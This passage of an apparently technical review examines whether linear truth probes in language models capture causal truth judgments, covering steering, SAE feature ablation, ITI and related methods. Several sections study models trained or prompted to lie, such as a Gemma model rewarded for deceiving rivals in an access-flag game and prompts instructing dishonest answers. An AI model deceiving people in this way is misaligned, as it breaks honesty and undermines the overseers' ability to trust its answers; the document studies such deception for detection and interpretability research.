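Qwen3-4B was the exception, with a rate of 45 to 100% without context and 11 to 100% with it. Adding context lowered the rate on seven of the eight datasets. The biggest drops were from 98% to 48% on claims accompanied by a company description, and from 57% to 11% on those accompanied by a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge. Some of these failures may have occurred because the steering was too weak. In 14 of Qwen's 16 conditions, the best strength was 50, the highest value listed for any model.

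High switching rates with and without context show that each condition has a direction that works there, but not that the same direction works in both. The researchers took each vector from the training part of a dataset, applied it to the held-out part, and selected a separate layer and strength for each condition. They report no test of whether a vector from prompts without context steers prompts with it, so the directions could differ enough that each would fail in the other condition.

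### One fixed direction before and after a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied a fixed direction across contexts in Gemma 3 27B. In their main experiments, they used a direction fitted on general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They fitted it on both bare questions and questions that followed an instruction to give opposite answers because it was "opposite day". A direction that only tracked the expected reply would fail on this mixture.

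They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it makes increasingly grand claims about chakras. The direction still separated right from wrong answers to general questions, but by the end it ranked wrong answers above right ones for questions about the conversation's topic. The reversal could also happen quickly. When two copies of a model argued about machine consciousness, the score swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

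For the steering test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer, where it predicts whether the answer is Yes or No. Pushing along this direction made the model more likely to answer Yes with no earlier conversation and after the conversation about consciousness, but more likely to answer No after the conversation about chakras.

A small example shows how a push can reverse without any change in what the probe reads. Let h = y·u, where y is +1 if the correct answer is Yes and −1 if it is No, and let the margin between Yes and No be

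m(h) = 2c(u·h)

Here c is +1 in ordinary text and −1 where the context calls for reversed answers. The probe u is always right. For a question whose correct answer is No, adding 2u in ordinary text moves the margin from −2 to +2, so the answer changes from No to Yes. In the reversed context, adding 2u moves the margin from +2 to −2, so the answer changes from Yes to No.

Something similar may have happened with the chakra questions, since the model's accuracy on them fell from 78% to 0% over the conversation. The set had equal numbers of Yes and No answers, so by the end the model was giving the opposite of the correct answer to every question. Accuracy on the consciousness questions fell only from 86% to 36%. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and two conversations are too few to establish it.

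The reading reversed in both conversations, but the effect of steering reversed in only one, so a reversed reading needn't come with a reversed steering effect. This comparison is loose because the readings used the answer itself, while the steering used the token before it and a different direction. For that reason, Lampinen and colleagues say their steering doesn't test the causal role of the direction they read.

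### Truth or the expected answer?

Opposite day also exposes a problem with the labels used to fit a probe. Most researchers fit truth directions on text where the expected answer is always the true one, so a probe that separates true from false answers also separates expected from unexpected ones. This ambiguity is exact in the access-flag game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, where the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, so the true and expected answers always match for allies and always differ for rivals.

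| Who asks | True flag | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The two labels are always opposites with rivals, so an ally-only probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1. In the main task, the model replies with a letter. Each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

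The clearest result comes from a Gemma-2-9B model that was trained with rewards to play the game and lied to rivals in every test. At the last layer, the ally-only probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true flag across three training runs, which means it scored 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true flag on the same activations, so the ally-only probe's low score isn't evidence that the model had lost or hidden the truth.

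The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The ambiguity doesn't necessarily make a probe follow the expected answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Separating truth from one alternative may not be enough either. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts for the same reason the game includes rivals, but their direction still reversed on the topics of later conversations.

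### Keeping the probe or fitting it again

A probe's score can change between contexts because the activations changed or because the researcher fitted a different probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* separates these explanations using 14 versions of the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, in Llama-3.1-8B. New probes fitted for each version, using only conversations with allies, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single probe, fitted on another version and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

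Frozen probes don't always do better than newly fitted ones. In another test, the model had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities. A frozen probe from the original task, fitted on both allies and rivals, scored as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The flag was still readable, but along a different direction from the one the frozen probe used.

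Even a change in prompt formatting can make a truth probe fail at some layers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted probes on plain statements in Llama-3.3-70B, then applied them without refitting to statements inside the markers that a chat program puts around a user's message. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. They didn't steer along these directions, so the results don't show whether steering would fail at the same layers.

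Someone steering a model in use relies on a vector fitted earlier, so the relevant score is the frozen one, which measures how well that vector still separates true from false in the new context. A high score from a new probe shows only that some direction separates them there. Even a high frozen score doesn't show what steering with the old vector would change.

### Choosing a direction to steer with

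*The Truth Was Never Gone* is explicitly about what probes measure, not whether the model uses that information, but its appendix includes the steering experiments where the ally-only direction usually moved answers more than the direction fitted on both groups. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, pushing along the direction fitted on both groups produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the push was 1.35 times the typical length of an activation. Replacing the whole activation did flip the answers, so the activation at that point in the model did affect them.

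A direction that tracks the expected answer may work well if a researcher only wants to change the model's output. If the goal is to change what the model treats as true, that direction can appear to succeed because the output changes, even when what the model treats as true does not. Fitting on text where truth and the expected answer differ at least rules out a direction that tracks only the expected answer, although the resulting direction may steer the model less strongly.

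The game can also separate the two kinds of effect. If a push makes the model treat the flag as 1, and the model then applies its rule about whom to deceive, it should answer 1 to allies and 0 to rivals. A push that acts directly on the answer should produce 1 for both.

The steering runs included only rivals, so they don't allow this comparison. In the instructed Gemma model at layer 32, moderate positive steering along either direction made the answer 1 more common. Steering the answer directly would have this effect, but so could steering a truth feature, if that feature strengthened an honest answer that competes with the lie. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

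A full test would choose the vector, layer and strength using one group, either allies or rivals, then apply them unchanged to both. The test would succeed if the answers to allies and rivals changed in opposite ways. It would be wrong to count this as a failure because the same steering did not make every answer more truthful.

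## Which parts of an accurate truth probe does the model use?

The experiments so far have steered with or removed a whole truth direction. But a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions can mix many kinds of information, and later layers may respond to only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split an accurate truth direction into components and tested them. They conclude that the components most prominent in a probe's weights mostly don't drive the model's answer. They have good evidence for this, but it doesn't show that the model ignores most of the information the probe uses.

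### A truth direction that allows for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, devised the direction to explain why probes fitted on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They approximate a statement's activation as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements gives a direction close to t_G + t_P, but the direction from false to true in negated statements is t_G − t_P.

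In this original version of the method, a regression predicts the activations from the labels, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the labels from the activations. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the solution is

t_G = ¼ (δ(affirmative) + δ(negated))

where each δ is a difference in means. Apart from its length, this is the average that Marks and Tegmark obtained by adding negated sentences to their city statements, and it cancels misleading features in the same way.

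A classifier built on t_G was 94% accurate on topics left out of the fitting, about the same as logistic regression. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither method was fitted on, it was 75% accurate, compared with 70% for logistic regression.

### From a direction to a list of features

Tiwari and colleagues tested this direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a prompt from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The prompt tells the model that it is dishonest and must assess the statement incorrectly, answering only "True" or "False". Long and colleagues found that this model's accuracy on affirmative and negated statements was above 95% under a neutral prompt, but fell to 16% on affirmative statements and 44% on negated ones under the deceptive prompt.

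The statements cover six topics, each in affirmative and negated form. At layer 20, on the last token before the answer, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the model often answered falsely. Removing t_G by directional ablation changed 18.1% of the answers.

To find out which parts of the direction mattered, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features:

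h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is a fixed direction and f_i is how strongly that feature is active. This SAE has 16,384 features, of which only a few are active at a time. If w is the truth direction, the probe's reading splits up in the same way:

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

They ranked the features by two measures. Alignment is the size of w·d_i, which shows how far the probe's reading would move if the feature became more active. Gradient sensitivity is the average size of ∂m/∂f_i, the rate at which the answer margin m would change as the feature's activation f_i changes.

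The two lists shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. The rank correlation was 0.10. Still, chance would give an overlap of only 0.6 features in the top 100, so a feature's alignment carries some information about the answer.

Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is. For example, a feature with w·d = 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 would rank higher on alignment than one with w·d = 0.3 and an activation of 5, but it would contribute only 0.09 to the reading, compared with 1.5. To allow for this, Tiwari and colleagues also made an activation-aware selection. They gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to reproduce the probe's reading with as few features as possible. Only 3 of the 16 features chosen this way were among the 16 most aligned.

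### Which features changed the answers

Each set of features was removed by subtracting every feature's contribution, f_i d_i, from the activation. The table gives averages over five runs of 600 statements each. Changes in the probe's reading are percentages of its original value, so removing the whole direction changes the reading by 100% by definition.

| Removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
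|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | 100% |
| 16 features, activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 features high on both lists (shared) | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 most aligned features | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| 16 features with the highest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the most aligned features changed the probe's reading over three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. It also took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the intervention can't explain why it flipped fewer answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips don't come from broken output.

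The shared features had a smaller advantage on new statements. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the direction and features using half the data and tested them on the other half, removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for removing 28 highly aligned features from outside the shared set.

The random features are a weak control. Few SAE features are active at once, so most of a random 16 will be inactive, and removing those changes nothing. Random features matched for activity would show more clearly how much of the effect depends on alignment or gradient.

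The activation-aware selection flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction, although it uses only the probe and the activations, not the output. So researchers can use a probe to find features that affect the answer, if they look at what the features contribute to the probe's reading and not just at the probe's weights. Among the five feature sets in the table, those that change the reading more also tend to flip more answers, with the shared set as the main exception.

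### Why both rankings miss important features

By the first-order formula, removing a feature changes the margin by about minus its activation times its gradient, so removing an inactive feature has no effect even if its gradient is steep. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested predictions based on this product in four models, on tasks such as naming a country's language or completing simple sums. In 91 to 97% of cases where removing a feature had any effect, the product correctly predicted whether the probability of the right answer would rise or fall.

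A linear probe correctly predicted the sign of a feature's effect in only 17 to 35% of cases. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last token, so it predicted zero effect for features active only at earlier tokens.

In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first had almost no effect on the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

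*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a similar division for text generation. Features steered well when their associated words matched their effect on the output, but poorly when those words matched only the text that activated them, even if the features looked relevant to the concept.

Alignment with a probe may be more useful for other concepts. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that, for sentiment, the features closest to a probe's direction were usually among those that four standard methods would choose for steering. But those methods rank features by how their activations differ between positive and negative texts, so the result shows that alignment agrees with other statistics and gives little evidence about what each feature does when used for steering.

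### Do the shared features work through the truth direction?

Tiwari and colleagues think the truth direction's effect is concentrated in the shared features, because 16 of them flip two-thirds as many answers as the whole direction does. The change in the probe's reading makes this interpretation hard to accept.

Removing a feature subtracts the whole vector f_i d_i, which has one part parallel to the truth direction and one perpendicular to it. Only the parallel part changes the probe's reading. Removing the shared features changed the reading by 4.9%, so it moved the activation about a twentieth as far along the truth direction as removing the direction itself. If the number of flipped answers were proportional to that movement, removing the shared features would have flipped about 1% of answers. It flipped 12.1%, so most of the effect probably comes from the perpendicular part.

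Subtracting only the component of each feature orthogonal to t_G would test this. If the flip rate stayed near 12%, the shared features could still be used to change the answer, but they wouldn't explain how the truth direction changes it. Checking whether the two interventions flip the same statements would also help.

Equally accurate probes can also rely on different features. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes with varying penalties on large weights. All were 98 to 100% accurate on their training data, but the 30 most important features changed with the penalty. The probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 with the unpenalized one. The researchers chose t_G partly because fitting it involves no such setting.

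### Most of the flips went from True to False

In a separate sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False. If the model had returned to honesty, its answers would have changed from True to False on false statements and from False to True on true ones.

Removing the features lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. That drop implies that, of the 90 answers that flipped, about 74 went from right to wrong and about 16 from wrong to right. The features influence the answer, but removing them mostly shifted the model toward the wrong answers that the deceptive prompt called for.

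More answers flipped from True to False than the reverse, partly because the model said True to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation. But the ablation also changed a larger share of the True answers (12%) than of the False ones (4%). This lean towards False could come from a weaker truth signal or from a simple bias against the word "True".

### Is 18% a low flip rate?

The flip rate has a ceiling that depends on how much the model's answers varied with truth to begin with, so comparing an AUROC of 0.98 with a flip rate of 18.1% may make the gap between reading and control look larger than it is.

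If half of the 800 statements were true, the reported totals imply that the model answered True to 79% of the true statements and 98% of the false ones. A statement's truth therefore changed the rate of True answers by only about 20 percentage points. An ablation that removed all information about truth and left the model answering True to everything would flip 90 of the 800 answers, or 11%. Under a neutral prompt, where the model is nearly always right, an ablation with the same effect would flip about half of them. Repeating the ablation with the neutral prompt would be a fairer test of how much the model depends on the direction.

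Large starting margins can also hide an effect, since an answer flips only when its margin changes sign. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this as one reason no answers flipped in two of their twelve sets of statements, affirmative ones about animals and negated ones about inventors. The average margin before ablation was 2.28, which makes True almost ten times as likely as False. (The appendix calls this the probe's margin, but its explanation fits the answer margin.) Removing the top 96 shared features lowered the average to 0.10 and flipped 31% of answers. Removing all 126 raised it back to 1.87 and flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the margin the other way.

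The model may also have other copies of the information about truth. In a different model, Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P and found that a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. In Gemma, if the ablation changed only the last token, where the probe reads, later layers could still get information about truth from the statement's tokens through attention. Fitting a new probe to later layers after the ablation would show whether they do.

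### Differences between kinds of statement

The effect varied with the kind of statement. In a sample of 70 statements from each of the twelve sets, removing the shared features flipped 24% of answers about Spanish translations, 19% about inventors and 11% about cities, but only 3% about chemical symbols. Across all six topics, it flipped 10.5% of answers to affirmative statements and 5.7% to negated ones. A direction designed to work equally well on both can therefore identify features that affect one more than the other, although different starting margins might explain some of the gap.

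These figures don't measure transfer to new domains, since all twelve sets contributed to the direction. To test whether the causal effect generalizes, one would choose the direction and its features without data from one topic, then remove them while the model judges that topic.

The results also come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one instruction. The SAE's reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, so the listed features left out part of each activation. The missing part can matter a great deal. When Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to a probe for cheating on programming tasks in another model, the reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's reading. Removing features then had almost no effect on the original probe's predictions, but this reflects the SAE's poor reconstruction more than the probe itself.

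### Tracing where a probe's reading comes from

Tiwari and colleagues split up the probe's score at the layer where the probe is applied. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead traced the score back through the earlier layers. They replaced part of each layer with sparse features that approximate that part's output, then calculated how much each feature contributed to the probe's score and to the model's most likely next token. This gave three groups of features for each prompt: those that contributed only to the score, only to the next token, or to both.

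Truthfulness is one of the four concepts studied, along with toxicity, sentiment and reasoning. The truth probe is a difference in means computed from statements about city locations, translations and other facts. Its accuracy is 88% at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares it with the toxicity probe in the same model.

| Features removed | Toxicity: fall in probe's score | Toxicity: next tokens changed | Truth: fall in probe's score | Truth: next tokens changed |
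|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute only to the probe | 60% | 0% | 29% | 25% |
| Contribute to both | 64% | 38% | 93% | 67% |
| Contribute only to the next token | Under 1% | 100% | Under 1% | 100% |

Most of the truth probe's score depended on features that the model also used to continue the text, and even the features that contributed only to the probe changed a quarter of the next tokens. The separation between features that affect the probe and features that affect the next token was much clearer for toxicity, where a large group of the features behind the probe's score had no effect on the next token.

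Palit and colleagues suggest that their method would let researchers steer a model's internal concepts and its output independently. But their experiments only remove features, and the truth results support that idea least. The percentages also come from interventions of different sizes, because the groups contain about 168 features for the truth probe alone and 297 for the next token alone.

They measured any change in the most likely next token, which is much broader than a change in a true-or-false verdict. A feature could alter how a sentence about Tokyo continues without affecting whether the model accepts the sentence as true. They repeated the experiment in Llama-3.2-1B, but the truth probe there was only 55% accurate, which is too close to guessing to show whether a working truth probe relies on separate features from those that affect the output.

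## Does steering carry over from true/false verdicts to freely written answers?

Marks and Tegmark's directions shifted verdicts on translations, but that doesn't show they would change what the model asserts when it writes freely. To shift a verdict, steering only has to change the relative probability of the words TRUE and FALSE. In a freely written answer, the model picks each token from its whole vocabulary, and the claim doesn't exist yet when steering begins. Adding a direction fitted on finished statements might lead the model to write true claims, or only to treat what it has already written as true.

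Comparing the probabilities of ready-made answers also doesn't test what a model writes. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Melbourne a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.03 and Canberra 0.02. If steering doubles Canberra's probability to 0.04, it passes a test that compares only Canberra with Sydney, even though the model still writes Melbourne. The SimpleQA margins that Ying and colleagues measured have the same limitation.

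### Steering through attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested truth steering on written answers, and later studies still use their method (ITI) as a baseline. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and store the output of every attention head at the last token.
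2. Fit a linear probe to each head's output and measure its accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting. The best head reached 83.3%, while many were close to 50%.
3. Select the most accurate heads, 48 in the main setting.
4. While the model writes, push the output of each selected head along its truth direction, and repeat this for every new token.

If z is a head's output, θ its truth direction and σ the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, the push is

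z′ = z + ασθ

Each head's output passes through a fixed linear map into the residual stream, so the pushes in one layer add up to a single constant vector. ITI is therefore ordinary steering with a vector built from selected heads.

Li and colleagues scored the answers with two fine-tuned language models, one for truth and one for informativeness. They multiplied the two scores to penalise evasive answers such as "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative. The table compares several kinds of direction, each at its own best strength. The last column reports a separate test of whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

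| Direction | Written answers judged true | True × informative | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| CCS (no truth labels) | 34.7% | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| Probe weights | 36.3% | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Difference in means | 45.1% | 42.3% | 28.8% |

Steering with the difference in means increased true answers almost three times as much as steering with the probe weights. Li and colleagues say that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful writing. The difference in means also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe weights did. But pushing harder along the probe weights wouldn't have closed the gap, because Li and colleagues had already searched for the best strength.

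Probe accuracy may be more useful for deciding where to steer. Steering only the heads with the most accurate probes gave a combined score of 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for steering all the heads. But Li and colleagues didn't compare the selected heads with the same number of randomly chosen ones, so the benefit could come from steering fewer heads rather than more accurate ones. *REAL* (2025) reports that a different way of selecting heads raised the share of truthful answers under ITI from 55% to 78% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, although only 28% of the answers counted as informative.

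### New benchmarks, but ready-made answers

All the results in the table come from TruthfulQA questions that Li and colleagues held out from the fitting. The results show that the directions work on new questions from the same benchmark, but they don't establish causal generality. To test the method on new domains, Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA unchanged to three other benchmarks.

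| Benchmark | Without steering | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 35.7% | 40.2% |

Accuracy rose on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, so the directions had some effect outside the benchmark that supplied them. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Li and colleagues compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a plausible false one written by GPT-4. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model didn't write its own answers on any of the three. Li and colleagues also don't report how a random direction would affect accuracy on these benchmarks.

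In their TruthfulQA results, steering improved written answers much more than ranking. Steering along the difference in means raised the share of true written answers by 13.5 percentage points, but the share of questions with a true answer ranked first by only 3.1. When they fitted the method on 5% of the questions, written answers improved by 17.5 points and ranking by 0.2. A gain of a few points in ranking on Natural Questions is therefore weak evidence of what the model would write there.

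### How hard to push

As Li and colleagues increased the strength of ITI, the combined score rose and then fell. Stronger steering made more answers true but also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. The prompt included an instruction to give that reply unless completely certain, so it was always an easy way to avoid a false claim. In Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%. Judging from the combined scores, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

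Steering corrected some answers. Without steering, LLaMA-7B wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and with steering it wrote that the pieces will break. Steering also made some correct answers false. The model had correctly denied that there is a type of music all Korean people enjoy, but after steering it wrote that there is one.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports a smaller effect from steering the residual stream at a single layer. The researchers fitted a direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617, so this test also stays within one benchmark. They scaled the direction to 5% of the average activation length, multiplied it by coefficients from −5 to 5, and added it at every token. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at −5 and 52% at +5.

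The table gives the total reduction in errors between the two extreme coefficients, in percentage points, for each of the six models. A negative number means errors increased. The perpendicular control is a random direction with its component along the truth direction removed.

| Model | Truth direction | Random | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
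| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The 9.1-point change in Qwen2-7B is clearly larger than the changes from the controls, but about half of it comes from making the model worse, so steering to reduce errors would gain only about 4 points. In Gemma-2-2B, the truth direction's effect was no larger in magnitude than the random direction's. The paper counts 7.3 points as specific to truth in that model, but most of that comes from subtracting the perpendicular direction's −4.5.

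The scoring method is also crude, because it counted an answer as correct if the answer shared more words with the benchmark's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. Many of the correct answers are denials, such as "Nothing in particular happens", so steering that made the model use more negative words could improve the score without making the model more accurate. The paper states that it did not test whether the causal effect transfers to other datasets.

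*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compares two versions of each of five base models, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. Its direction is the difference between the two versions' average activations, so it separates differently trained models rather than true and false statements within one model. In four of the five models, probes fitted on TruthfulQA separated the two versions on MMLU with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

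Zolfaghari tested steering on 60 held-out TruthfulQA questions per setting and not on MMLU, so the evidence that the direction works on a new domain covers only classification. He added the "dishonest" direction to the model trained on correct answers and measured how often it answered incorrectly. The first attempts, at a fixed strength, had negligible or inconsistent effects, including none at all in two of seven runs.

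Zolfaghari then set the strength as a multiple of the average activation length, from −2 to 2. Every run now showed some change, but in none did the error rate rise steadily with the coefficient. Between the two extremes it rose by 1.7 to 25 percentage points, and each rate had a standard error of about 6.5 points. The largest rise was in Llama-3.1-8B, where the error rate was 53% without steering, 80% at +1 and 78% at −1, so steering in either direction increased errors by about the same amount. Many of the steered outputs that Zolfaghari inspected were strings of repeated tokens, and Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion.

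Even the weakest of these scaled pushes was as long as a typical activation, and four times as long as the strongest push in *The Confidence Manifold*. Zolfaghari also steered at the layer where the probe did best, which was one of the first three in every model but one. Zolfaghari did not test weaker pushes or the middle layers, where other researchers have had more success.

Steering failed more uniformly in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which covers seven models from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Pushing along a probe's direction at six strengths, three positive and three negative, never turned a false answer into a correct one. According to the paper, the direction may only be correlated with false answers, or the intervention may have been badly chosen, since it changed one token position at one layer. ITI, by contrast, pushes again at every new token. Some of the models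 may also have lacked the facts they needed, which steering cannot supply.

### A different vector for each question

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TruthFlow* that no single vector can work well for every question. They took the difference between the activations for a right and a wrong answer to each TruthfulQA question, and found that many of these differences pointed away from the overall trend. They trained a small network to predict this difference using the activation at the end of the question. For each new question, the network produces a vector, which the method adds at every token in one middle layer.

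They also tested the method on written answers to questions from other benchmarks. This test is the most direct evidence here on whether steering generalizes. The table gives the share of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that GPT-4 judged true. HaluEval is a set of questions for testing whether models invent facts.

| Test questions | No steering | ITI, fixed vectors | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
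| TruthfulQA, held out | 52.3% | 54.5% | 64.8% |
| HaluEval, new domain | 36.7% | 25.8% | 36.8% |
| Natural Questions, new domain | 57.8% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA, new domain | 64.0% | 58.6% | 64.9% |

TruthFlow beat the fixed vectors on all three new benchmarks, but it improved on the unsteered model by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, compared with 12.5 points on TruthfulQA. On Natural Questions, the gain was about 8 more true answers out of 3,610, well within sampling error. Wang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their results are better evidence that TruthFlow does little harm in new domains than that it makes answers there more truthful.

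The fixed vectors worsened written answers on the same two question sources where Li and colleagues had found better ranking. The model was different, so the change from ranking to writing may not be the only reason. In these experiments, ITI also lowered the share of true answers on TruthfulQA itself in four of the six models. *REAL* similarly reports that ITI fails on Qwen and Llama-3.1, probably because attention heads in those models share some of their computation, as they do in Llama-3-8B. A fixed vector that worked well on TruthfulQA might transfer better.

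The comparison also doesn't show that the gain comes from tailoring the vector to each question, because TruthFlow keeps only the part of each vector that lies along a few directions shared by the training questions. Without this step, the tailored vectors raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA only from 52.3% to 53.6% in Llama-3-8B, so most of the gain there depended on the shared directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the tailored vectors alone raised the share from 64.3% to 70.2%, and adding the step raised it to 76.5%.

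*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares an adaptive method, COBRAS, with a stronger fixed vector, a plain difference in means added to the residual stream. COBRAS recalculates the direction for each activation, pulling it towards nearby examples of true answers and away from nearby false ones. On TruthfulQA, COBRAS had the best combined score for truth and informativeness in all four models, but the fixed vector achieved 59 to 89% of COBRAS's gain over no steering. In Mistral-7B, the score was 36.9% without steering, 63.2% with the fixed vector and 66.4% with COBRAS.

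To test transfer to new domains, they fitted every method on TruthfulQA and tested it on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, again by ranking ready-made answers. Several methods lost accuracy, especially on Natural Questions, while COBRAS stayed among the best. However, COBRAS has the advantage of a gate that weakens or switches off steering when a question looks unlike the fitting data. The gate can preserve the model's accuracy without showing that the direction works in the new domain.

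A gate can also limit the harm that a fixed vector does to other tasks. When Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate to four steering methods in Llama-3.1-8B, including the fixed difference in means, accuracy on MMLU and on school mathematics problems returned to near its unsteered level. The gate lowered the combined score on TruthfulQA by 1.8 to 4.5 points. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) also varies the strength of steering. It uses probes to assess the answer as the model writes it, and leaves correct answers alone. It reports gains on other datasets, but only in multiple-choice form.

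These failures on new benchmarks don't yet show that a vector can classify freely written answers in a domain where it fails to steer them. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dalili and colleagues report whether the fixed vectors still separated true from false answers on the new questions, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes fitted on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, so they tended to rank false answers above true ones. ITI also did the most damage to written answers on HaluEval. The models and directions were different, but a vector that points the wrong way in a new domain would explain both results.

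## When steering changes the answer, has it changed the truth judgment?

If a model labels a false statement TRUE after a truth direction is added, its truth judgment may have changed, but several other changes inside the model can produce the same answer. A changed judgment would also affect what the model goes on to infer, and most experiments record only the answer.

### Other ways to change an answer

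Steering may simply make the model more likely to output a particular word. If a vector makes TRUE more likely after any text, adding it switches the model's answers on false statements to TRUE, and subtracting it switches its answers on true statements to FALSE. Such a vector could get an NIE near 1 both ways on Marks and Tegmark's steering test. A word bias could also explain why 86 of the 90 answers that flipped in one of Tiwari and colleagues' experiments went from True to False.

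Steering may instead make the model more likely to agree with whatever the user says. Replacing TRUE with "Yes" or "Correct" would not reveal this, because those words also express agreement.

Steering may also change the model's confidence, as when the general direction raised the probability of both answers in Ying and colleagues' experiment. Or it may damage the computation so much that the model's answer no longer depends on the statement. Either effect can produce a sizable NIE. For example, with the earlier averages of +0.7 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, steering that leaves the model with no preference brings both averages to 0. The NIE is then 0.5/1.2 = 0.42 from false to true and 0.7/1.2 = 0.58 from true to false.

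These two scores add up to 1, and that is no accident. If adding and subtracting both leave the model at the same average answer c, then

(c − m⁻)/(m⁺ − m⁻) + (m⁺ − c)/(m⁺ − m⁻) = 1

whatever c is. In the 13B model, Marks and Tegmark's difference in means from cities scored .77 and .90, which add up to 1.67. Confusion or damage of this kind can't account for that, but a vector that favours the word TRUE still could.

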